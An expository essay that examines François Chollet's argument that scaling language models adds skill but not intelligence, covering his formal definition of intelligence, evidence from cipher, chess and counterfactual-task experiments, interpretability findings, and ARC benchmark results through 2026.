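# Chollet's argument that scaling language models adds skill but not intelligence

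## The difference between skill and intelligence

François Chollet is an AI researcher who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as a test of machine intelligence. He later co-founded ARC Prize (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which runs the ARC benchmarks and pays people who beat them. His best-known argument is that making language models larger gives them more skill but not more intelligence.

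A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model on a very large collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. Narrower stages follow. In a June 2024 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll for the Mindscape podcast, Chollet said that every company training such models employed several thousand people to write, correct and rate answers. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

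Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation. Researchers found that prediction error falls predictably as these grow, a pattern they call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computation, for example, cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Larger models also did better on exams and reasoning tests, and many people in the field concluded that further scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). For Chollet, AGI means a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

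Chollet accepts that language models score higher on benchmarks as they scale, but he disputes what those scores measure. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a June 2024 debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models could pass all the benchmarks of the day from memory, so a model with a bigger memory naturally passed more of them.

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for.
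2. A language model handles a task by retrieval. It selects a transformation stored in its weights, which Chollet calls a vector program, and applies it. It does not build new procedures.
3. Scaling up pre-training adds stored programs. The model can do more things, but it still does them by retrieval.
4. The world keeps producing tasks that no training collection covers.
5. Therefore scaling adds skill and not intelligence, and it will not by itself produce AGI.

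Premises 2 and 3 are claims about machines, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them. Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 4 is Chollet's reason for thinking the definition matters. He still held the core of this view in 2025. The abstract of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, opens with the claim that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization."

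### The 2019 definition

Chollet's definition of intelligence predates the boom in language models. When Chollet (2019) published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the field's most prominent achievements were programs that beat champions at games. He argued that such victories reveal little about a machine's intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill at a fixed task by writing in the knowledge by hand or supplying unlimited practice. Given enough examples, even a hashtable would be enough, though it only looks up the stored answer for a matching case and nobody thinks it is intelligent. ARC Prize still talks of "buying" skill when it explains its own definition of AGI. The short version of that definition, given in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, is that intelligence is the ability to learn new things. Programs can win at chess and Go, but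 they can't go and learn English.

A skill score does not measure generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task. For example, a program trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs can correctly sort a new one. Broad generalization covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the makers did not foresee. Examples would be a car that can drive itself anywhere or a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019, the only examples he could give were humans and possibly some other animals.

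He then turned the idea into a formula. For a chosen range of tasks, a system's intelligence is the average, over those tasks, of

**value × skill × expected [ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]**

Skill here is a threshold that the system has to reach, and value is a weight for how much the task matters to whoever is doing the measuring. "Expected" means an average over the possible courses of training, or curricula, each weighted by its probability. Averaging over tasks keeps a specialist from scoring well on the strength of one trick, and averaging over curricula keeps a single lucky choice of lessons from deciding the result. The fraction needs more explanation:

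- **Generalization difficulty** compares two programs: the shortest one that performs perfectly on the training material, and the shortest one that reaches the required skill on the test. It is the share of the test program that one still has to find out after being handed the training program. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1.
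- **Priors** are the share of the test program that the system contained before training began. They also run from 0 to 1.
- **Experience** is the useful information that the system receives during training, added up step by step on the same scale. It can go well above 1, because a slow learner has to receive the same information many times, and each time counts.

Priors and experience together represent the system's total exposure to the problem. The score applies to whatever does the learning, not to the finished product. Chollet told Carroll that a chess engine has zero intelligence, as does any program that a person has fully worked out in advance, because the intelligence was the programmer's.

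Nobody can compute this number exactly, because Chollet measures every quantity in the fraction by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. No general method can find that length. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, including those that never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity. Chollet says that practical use needs a "computable approximation." *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts his definition without the mathematics, notes that researchers could quantify its terms in other ways, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

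Even a rough estimate of experience also requires knowing what went into a model's training. Mike Knoop, Chollet's partner in the prize, complained in the debate with Patel that the papers on GPT-4 and Gemini gave no technical detail.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up and illustrate only the fraction. There is one task and one course of training for each system, and value and skill are both set to 1. All the systems pass the test equally well.

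| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, learns quickly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| B, learns slowly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 |
| C, practices on near-copies of the test | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 |

Systems A, B and C tie on an ordinary leaderboard. By Chollet's measure, A is eight times as intelligent as B on this task because B needed far more exposure to reach the same skill. B repeated the same lessons, so the gap between its lessons and the test stayed the same. C had as much experience as B, but its training material nearly covers the test. A program that fits this material almost passes the test already, so the numerator of C's score is also smaller. With complete coverage, the numerator and the score are both zero, however well the system performs.

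### Why memory is not enough

Someone could accept all of this and still ask why the denominator matters. If a system can do everything, the amount of training it needed concerns only the people who paid for it. Patel raised this objection almost immediately, asking why language models must also handle what they have not seen if they get to see everything.

Chollet answered that nobody can train a system on everything it will meet, partly because the space of possible tasks is infinite, but above all because the world changes every day. He compared people with insects. Many insects, he said, get by on behavior fixed in their genes, which links a stimulus to a suitable response. Had the human environment been as static and predictable as that requires, evolution would have found the perfect fixed program for people too, and they would have had no use for intelligence. (Real insects are a little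 cleverer than this. Honeybees learn which colors and scents go with food.)

His other comparison comes from strategy games in which fog covers part of the map. The player has never seen some regions and knows others only as they once were. With a complete map that never changed, the player could memorize the best route between every pair of points and never plan again. Chollet compares life to the foggy map, where the places are possible future situations and intelligence is the method for finding a route.

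The appeal to infinity is weak by itself, because a finite memory can cover an infinite range of tasks if it holds the right procedures. A child who has learned how to add, for example, can do any of infinitely many sums. The argument from change is better, since a procedure may stop being the right one. Even then, developers can retrain the model, and they often do. Intelligence is then needed only for whatever turns up between training runs and for anything too rare or too local to get into the training data. That could be a small part of life or most of it. Chollet said that every hour of every day held more novelty than a language model could handle, but he offered no measurement. He also allowed that memorization could automate almost anything that stays the same.

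### The charge of stipulation

If a model acquires enough skills, it eventually seems perverse to deny that it is intelligent. When Chollet agreed that larger models pick up more general ways of reasoning, Patel asked whether that wasn't intelligence. Chollet said it wasn't, because "general intelligence is not task-specific skill scaled up to many skills." To a critic, this definition seems to guarantee his conclusion, since anything a model masters is then counted as skill. Patel complained that people say a child has learned algebra but that a model has memorized it.

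Chollet replies that skill and intelligence can occur separately in practice. He told Carroll that some physics students cram past papers, learn to recognize each type of problem and put in the new numbers. They can score very high without understanding the concepts, but they fail when given a new kind of problem, while a clever student who memorized nothing does well. He made the same contrast between GitHub, a website that stores an enormous number of programs, and a programmer, who knows far less but can write new ones. Storing a thousand times more programs would make GitHub bigger without giving it that ability. He also told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a truly novel task, so his thesis can be tested and is not purely verbal.

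This seems to me-proof the distinction, though not his claim to the word.

Chollet's argument supports a distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it, but it doesn't establish that "intelligence" means the latter. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he was not offering the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

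The choice of word still affects claims about AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term and that no generally accepted test exists. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do most paid work could fully accept Chollet's definition of intelligence and still expect scaling to produce AGI.

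### How to count pre-training

A harder objection accepts the formula but disputes how it is applied to people and models. Patel argued that people do not start from nothing either, since evolution shaped human perception over billions of years and a child needs years of drills before calculus. On this view, if evolution counts as priors and school as ordinary education, there is no clear reason to count pre-training as cramming.

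System B's score depends on whether its experience is counted from before or after pre-training. Suppose most of that experience came from pre-training. If the count starts before pre-training, B scores 0.125. If it starts afterwards, B might already hold 0.6 of the solution and need only 0.3 of further experience. The generalization difficulty also has to fall, say to 0.3, because the formula discounts whatever the system held at the start. The same machine then scores 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.33.

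Chollet conceded to Patel that most of what people learn in school is memorized and that reasoning needs memory to supply its building blocks, but he said people "are not limited to just a memory." He also estimated, in conversation with Carroll, that a language model has memorized about ten thousand times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime.

Chollet's answer on evolution goes back to his 2019 paper, where he described evolution as a very low-bandwidth channel that can encode in genes only what affects survival and stays stable for a very long time. Nobody is born knowing chess openings, but a pre-training collection contains them, along with algebra exercises and old exam papers, so the comparison with cramming is fair for tests on those subjects.

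But in the same paper, Chollet distinguishes innate priors that are knowledge about the world from those that are ways of learning, and he holds that the ways of learning are intelligence itself. If pre-training also makes a model better at learning, then by his own account scaling has added some intelligence. He came close to conceding this when Patel asked why bigger models learn from fewer examples. He said they have more reusable building blocks, though these help only when the new material resembles the old. That answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in the same conversation that scaling does not increase a system's intelligence "one bit."

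Patel's example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language that was absent from its pre-training data and had fewer than 200 living speakers, after Google gave it a dictionary and grammar book. Patel thought pre-training had given the model this ability to learn. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found the template it needed in its vast training data and was reusing it. He had not looked inside the model to check, and his argument against counting pre-training as a gain in intelligence depends on that assumption being right.

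## Whether language models retrieve programs or build new ones

Chollet's guess about Gemini came from his general picture of how language models work. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) compared a language model to a database of programs and a prompt to a search query. If models also build programs they never stored, pre-training has given them some of what he calls intelligence.

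### Vector programs

Chollet starts from word2vec, a small model that Google researchers built in 2013. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Training pulls the vectors of words that often occur together closer to each other. The researchers noticed that directions in this space had acquired meanings, although nobody had trained the model to produce them. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3) and "king" at (5, 1). Then king − man + woman = (5, 3), which is where "queen" should be. Adding the same difference, woman − man, turns other male nouns into female ones, and adding a different vector turns singulars into plurals.

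Language models also represent words, or pieces of words, as vectors. Self-attention, their central mechanism, recomputes each vector as a weighted mix of the vectors around it, giving more weight to those that are already close. A model repeats this over dozens of layers. Chollet argues that the resulting space is continuous, meaning that a small move changes the meaning only slightly. He also argues that it is interpolative, meaning that a point halfway between two others has an in-between meaning. He bases this on attention alone, but most of the parameters in a standard model are in other layers, which transform each vector in more complicated ways, so it doesn't follow that the whole model only blends vectors.

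In word2vec, adding one fixed vector to a word's vector makes the word plural. A large model can store far more complex transformations, which Chollet calls vector programs. He thinks a model contains millions of them. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" act as a program key, which points to a location in the space of programs. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs. A slightly different wording points to a neighboring location and retrieves a slightly different program, which is why rewording a prompt changes the answer.

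Retrieval in this sense can produce more than was stored in the database. Chollet writes that interpolation can lead to generalization as well as to hallucination (fluent output that is false). He also calls the database "only a mental model" and recommends keeping several others in mind. He explains the idea in the post but doesn't test it.

### Two meanings of reasoning

In the 2024 debate with Patel, Chollet gave two definitions of reasoning. In the first, a solver recognizes the type of problem, retrieves a matching template from memory and runs it with the new values. In the second, the solver has no suitable program and has to build one on the spot from pieces of existing programs. Chollet was willing to call both reasoning, but he thought that the second was dramatically harder and that language models only did the first.

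Patel and Chollet were discussing GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems on which the best models already scored about 95%. Patel read out a problem about a class of 30 in which a fifth of the students are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. The task is to find how many are another age. The solution is to take each fraction of 30, add the results (6 + 10 + 3 = 19) and subtract the total from 30, which leaves 11. Patel said this takes several steps of reasoning. Chollet called GSM8K a "memorization benchmark", because a finite set of such patterns is enough to pass it.

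Chollet also argued that Gemini had found and reused a template when it translated Kalamang, a language from Indonesian New Guinea, with the help of a grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues later studied where this ability comes from. They found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. This partly supports Chollet's view, because the model was using material that was new to it, but more as examples to imitate than as rules to apply.

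Chollet told Patel that humans are "never really doing pure memorization or pure reasoning." Even someone proving a theorem, he said, mixes real search with intuitions about the shape of earlier proofs. So the dispute is about whether models can build new programs at all, and to what extent.

Patel suggested that the middle layers of a model might already be searching for programs and combining them. Chollet answered, "Possibly. Why not?" but said that the models should then be able to solve his ARC puzzles, whose solutions are very short programs. He inferred how the models work from what they failed to do, so his conclusion depends on how reliable those failures are as evidence.

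### The Caesar cipher

Chollet's clearest example of such a failure was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The same rule turns HELLO into KHOOR with a shift of 3 and QNUUX with a shift of 9. According to Chollet, models could handle shifts of 3 or 5, because those are common in examples on the internet, but failed at a shift like 9. He concluded that they had memorized particular cases instead of learning the general algorithm.

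A month after the interview came out, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) published a controlled test in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers, using every shift from 1 to 25. Some strings were common words and others were nonsense. When asked for the answer directly, GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts, which is close to what Chollet described. When the prompt showed it how to work letter by letter, its accuracy rose to 32% on average. Its accuracy was almost perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters.

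Accuracy fell as the shift grew toward 12 and then recovered toward 25, which suggests counting through the alphabet. A solver can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward, so the number of steps for a shift of *n* is the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n*. Chollet said that the value of *n* should not matter to a system that has the algorithm, but it does matter to one that counts and sometimes makes mistakes. If one step in a hundred goes wrong, the solver gets a seven-letter word right 81% of the time at shift 3 and 53% of the time at shift 9, even though it knows the rule equally well in both cases.

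Accuracy jumped at shift 13, even though it needs the most steps. Internet forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it is by far the most common shift in online text. Prabhakar and colleagues take the jump as a sign of memorization. It is better evidence for Chollet than the contrast between shifts 3 and 9, because shift 13 is familiar but not easy. GPT-4 also often gave the right final answer at shift 13 after making mistakes in its written steps, as though it had another way to reach the answer. The researchers conclude that the model was both memorizing and reasoning, though its reasoning was noisy.

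In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that GPT-4o encoded English text with a Caesar cipher correctly 64% of the time at shift 3 and never at shift 9. But when they asked it for a Python function that does the encoding, every function it wrote was correct at every shift. So it had the general algorithm as code but couldn't reliably carry out the steps itself. They suggest that it had memorized the code, which is plausible. Even so, Chollet's statement that models store only specific cases was too strong.

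Models that write out long reasoning before they answer mostly avoid this failure. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first well-known model of this kind, was still uneven. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview's decoding accuracy ranged from 47% when the answer was an improbable string to 92% when it was a probable one. On the less probable answers, it also did worse at shift 12 than at shift 13. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports a later test across all 25 shifts, in which Llama 3.1 405B scored 44%, GPT-4o scored 80%, and o3-mini scored between 94% and 98%, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. At its best, o3-mini made ten mistakes in 625 words. The words were all common, so the test doesn't show whether improbable answers still cause errors, but a model that could decode only the popular shifts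 could not have scored so high.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Ciphers are one case of a broader method, which is to change the rules of a task that models do well and see how much of their performance remains. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks. For example, they had models add in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked simple control questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that a model had understood the new rule.

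GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues infer that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. Most people would also be slower at arithmetic in base 9. A year later, the gap had shrunk. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. The gap could return when they made a task harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, the model was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

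In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing only the names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did noticeably better on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, lowered scores more, in some cases by up to 65%.

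The changed numbers in this study don't test Chollet's distinction between retrieving programs and building new ones, though people often cite the study in his support. He says models can fill a stored template with new values, so a model that passes may still be retrieving a program, while failure when the numbers change shows something less capable than retrieval. The irrelevant remark is a better test because the solver has to decide which template applies, though a model could fail that part merely because school problems rarely include useless information.

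The best recent evidence for retrieval comes from chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a move in 1,500 positions of varying familiarity. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that has learned them should always play legally. The table gives the share of illegal moves at each model's lowest reasoning setting.

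| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known opening | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Some of Claude's moves counted as illegal only because they were badly written, and nobody tested people on the same positions. Still, a jump in illegal moves from almost none to more than half is hard to explain if the models were applying the rules directly.

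It is less clear how much reasoning helps. GPT-5 played much better in all types of positions when it could reason at moderate length. Pleiss and colleagues stress that its average loss per move fell by 77% in familiar positions but only 65% in scattered ones, and they suggest that reasoning mainly improves retrieval. I would not read much into the percentages alone, because the average loss in scattered positions was much larger to begin with. It fell from roughly eight and a half pawns per move to three, while the average in familiar positions fell from half a pawn to about a tenth.

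### What researchers found inside models

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it produced them, so some researchers have looked at the training data and the weights. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each of five million training documents influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple math problems, they usually didn't contain the answer but tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, as a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to different problems of the same type. The models had evidently learned procedures and not just answers. Chollet would agree, since by "vector program" he means a stored procedure.

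A small network shows how training can produce such a procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It saw only 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After much more training it suddenly got the others right too, an effect called grokking. The researchers worked out from the weights that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle. It combined angles with identities such as

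**cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b**

and read the sum off the result. Nobody had given it this method. The general circuit had been growing gradually beneath the memorized answers, and the sudden improvement came when training removed them.

The network here built a new program during training, over thousands of updates to its weights. But Chollet's claim is about what a model does with a new task after training.

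In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced what happens at that later stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another looked up the last digit of 6 + 9, and the model combined the two results to get 95. It used the same lookup in unrelated texts where a sum was only implied.

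These models do combine stored pieces to suit the prompt, and the experiment with California shows that the intermediate step affects the answer. But that chain is short, and the researchers could give a satisfying account of the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how long such chains get when a model does something more impressive.

### Interpolation in many dimensions

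Some critics reject the word "interpolation". *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun (2021), uses a strict geometric definition. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the training points. On a line, this means it lies between the lowest and highest training points. For points drawn from a standard bell-curve distribution in *d* dimensions, the number of training points needed to make a new point likely to fall inside grows roughly as 2^(d/2) ÷ d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. Real images and texts have far more dimensions, so by this definition a model that handles new images or texts well is nearly always extrapolating.

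Chollet uses "interpolation" differently, to mean moving along a curved surface that the model has learned, on which the points between two handwritten digits are also plausible digits. He points out in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that averaging the pixels of two digits usually gives a smudge instead. Balestriero and colleagues partly anticipated this answer. They also tested the internal spaces of trained networks and found that new images still mostly fell outside the shape enclosing the training images.

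I think their result refutes the literal claim that neural networks "only interpolate". It does much less to undermine Chollet's actual claim that models handle what resembles their training data and fail on what does not. They conclude that the geometric definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. But Chollet's reply is hard to test without an independent way to measure distance along the learned surface, because "near the training data" can come to mean whatever the model gets right. Patel made this complaint when he said that any success with novelty would just be called interpolation.

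### When recombination becomes synthesis

Grokking was the most difficult part of the debate for Chollet. Patel offered it as proof that networks can move from memorizing to generalizing. Chollet replied that it was an old phenomenon and an instance of the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best. A network under pressure to compress prunes its list of answers until a simpler rule remains. He called this "memorization plus regularization", and when Patel asked if that was generalization, he agreed at once. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025), by contrast, treats memorization and generalization as distinct solutions that a network can reach, rather than as points on a continuum.

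Patel then argued that one program that performs many skills takes up less room than many separate programs, so compression should push larger models toward increasingly general programs, and eventually toward fluid intelligence. Chollet accepted most of this, but not the last step. He said that models have limited room, so they express each new program in terms of pieces they already have, which gives them "some degree of generalization." But because a model is a smooth curve fitted to data, he held, it can generalize only locally, and going further takes an explicit search through combinations of programs.

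That last step is an assertion. The modular-addition network is also a smooth curve fitted to data, and it learned an exact rule that covers every pair, so being a smooth curve does not stop a model from representing such a rule. Chollet's argument is stronger if it is about search, because an ordinary model makes one pass through its layers for each piece of text it produces, which leaves little room to try a combination, reject it and try another. He said as much when he described the options as ends of a spectrum. A conventional search program combines 100 to 200 simple operations in very deep ways, while a language model combines millions of building blocks shallowly. When Patel pressed him further, he said it was "a matter of degree."

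If the difference between retrieving and building programs is a matter of degree, no single success will settle which one a model does. A model that solves a cipher at shift 9, for example, could be using a stored general rule. An outsider also can't easily judge what is unfamiliar to a model. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded messages without any written reasoning. It generally did worse as the shift along the list of computer characters grew. But it was nearly perfect at a shift of 118,784, which turns the letters into Byzantine musical symbols that an outsider would expect to be unfamiliar.

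A better test would use a model whose training data researchers can inspect, and a rule that is absent from the data but made of parts that are common in it. One such rule is a cipher that shifts each letter forward by the number of vowels before it in the word, so that HELLO becomes HEMMP and WATER becomes WAUFT. Researchers would show the model a few pairs without stating the rule and ask it to encode another word. They would then add equally familiar parts to the rule, one at a time. If the model is mostly retrieving, its accuracy should collapse after one or two additions, and more time to reason should hardly help. If it can build programs, its accuracy should decline slowly and recover when it has longer to search. Researchers could also disable the model's internal representation of one part, such as vowel counting, and check whether the answers change as the rule predicts.

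I know of no experiment that does all of this on a leading model. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and a rule stops being new once it is published and models have trained on it. Chollet's ARC puzzles come closest as a behavioral test. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unstated rule, and the designers try to make every rule new.

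## What the ARC benchmarks showed from 2019 to 2026

In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) give an example puzzle from the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. It shows a few pairs of small grids. In the first grid of each pair, single colored cells are scattered on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that every red cell has gained four yellow cells at its corners and every blue cell has gained four orange cells along its sides. The solver then gets a new first grid and has at most two attempts to fill in the second, cell by cell.

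Solvers need only core knowledge to find the rule. Psychologists use that term for the grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry that children have by about age four. Nobody can measure the priors and experience in Chollet's formula, so he tried to make a test that requires very little of either.

The organizers publish 800 puzzles and keep another 200 hard ones unpublished. Half of the unpublished puzzles are fully private, and the only programs tested on them run offline on the contest's machines. The other half are "semi-private", because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, where they could leak. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The 85% that Chollet often gives as the average person's score comes from the easier public training puzzles.

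Larger models raised scores only slightly in four years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The winner of the 2020 contest got 20% without a neural network, by trying combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues later worked out that the entries to that contest together solved 49% of the private set, so blind search could solve nearly half of a test meant to require intelligence.

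### What Chollet said would change his mind

In June 2024 Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that language models were on track to AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach that score. If one did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorization. He would accept that language models were on track if they adapted on the spot to truly new tasks in a critical mass of cases. He also conceded that ARC might have flaws.

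Chollet's proviso was reasonable, but with training data usually secret, it meant that a high score could never settle the matter by itself.

Patel also suggested that the low scores came from the format, since the models received each grid as a string of digits, which people would find hard to read too. Chollet answered that the grids were small, and that a model fine-tuned on some puzzles (given a little further training on them) could solve slight variations, so it could evidently read the format.

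### Fine-tuning and program search

The best language-model results at the time came from Jack Cole, whose model had only 240 million parameters. Cole first trained it on millions of generated puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, he fine-tuned a separate copy on that puzzle's examples before asking for the answer. This approach scored about 35%. According to Chollet, it scored only 1% or 2% without the fine-tuning on each test puzzle.

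This was the first strong case of test-time adaptation, meaning search, extended reasoning or training done while a system works on a particular task. It supports Chollet in two ways. First, training on millions of similar puzzles achieved almost nothing alone, so ARC did resist the brute-force training he worried about. Second, the score rose when the model could change in response to the puzzle. When Patel said that many believers in scaling saw adaptation as a simple addition, Chollet replied, "It is everything." By November 2024 Cole's team, MindsAI, had reached 55.5% on the private set.

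Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used GPT-4o without changing its weights. In Greenblatt (2024), *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he describes having the model write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle and running them on the examples. He then showed it where the 12 most promising failures had gone wrong, and it wrote about 3,000 corrections. He chose the answers by majority vote among the programs that fit the examples. This method scored 50% on a sample of public puzzles, and a version with fewer programs later scored 43% on the semi-private set. Corrections accounted for 13 of the 50 points. Before corrections, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points.

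Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must be learning something from the examples in its prompt. Picking the best of a few thousand programs works only if a correct one is likely to be among them. If one in 2,000 of GPT-4o's programs is correct, for instance, a sample of 6,000 will contain at least one correct program about 95% of the time, whereas 6,000 random Python programs would almost certainly contain none. The interpreter that ran the programs couldn't have made correct ones more likely. He also found that GPT-4o misread the colors in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, which explained some of its failures.

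Chollet answered that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", a hybrid of a neural network and explicit symbolic rules, and that he had recommended such hybrids all along. In 2020 he had proposed using neural networks to guide program search. One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that if any use of Python counts, the claim that hybrids are necessary has no interesting content. Another thought the claim was still meaningful, because a language model that produced the right grid directly from the puzzle would refute it.

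### o3

OpenAI's o3 did roughly that six months after the debate. Like o1-preview, it was a reasoning model that wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives its semi-private score as 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. On the 400 harder public puzzles, the cheaper setting cost $6,677, or about $17 each. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, multiplied the $6,677 by 172 and estimated that the expensive setting cost about $1.15 million, which is nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

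Chollet revised his view the same day. He credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison 2024). He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought as though they were programs written in English, which would make it a program synthesizer and be consistent with his theory. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just an LLM trained with RL", and o3 as more of the same. RL, or reinforcement learning, rewards a model during training for good results, such as correct answers.

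If McAleese was right, a language model passed 80% within Chollet's year. The proviso about similar puzzles is only a limited defense, because the ARC public training set OpenAI used to train o3 contains 400 easy puzzles, and Chollet had been talking about millions. His narrower claim about pre-training held up better. The rise from 5% to 75.7% followed a new kind of training and much more computation per puzzle, and nobody had achieved a similar gain by making GPT-4o larger. But developers can also scale reinforcement learning and thinking time.

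### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet was already preparing a harder set of puzzles. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that he expected o3 to score below 30% on it, while a smart person would still score over 95%. The new set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025 with the same format but more complex rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle.

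The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% at 20 cents a puzzle, using many synthetic puzzles and fine-tuning on each test puzzle. Commercial models were not bound by the contest's budget limit. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro running inside a program by the startup Poetiq, which had the model propose, check and revise solutions. Gemini alone scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle, and Poetiq's program raised the cost to $31.

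In 2026 the winning score rose to 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system achieved this score on the private set and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. All the winning programs run offline.

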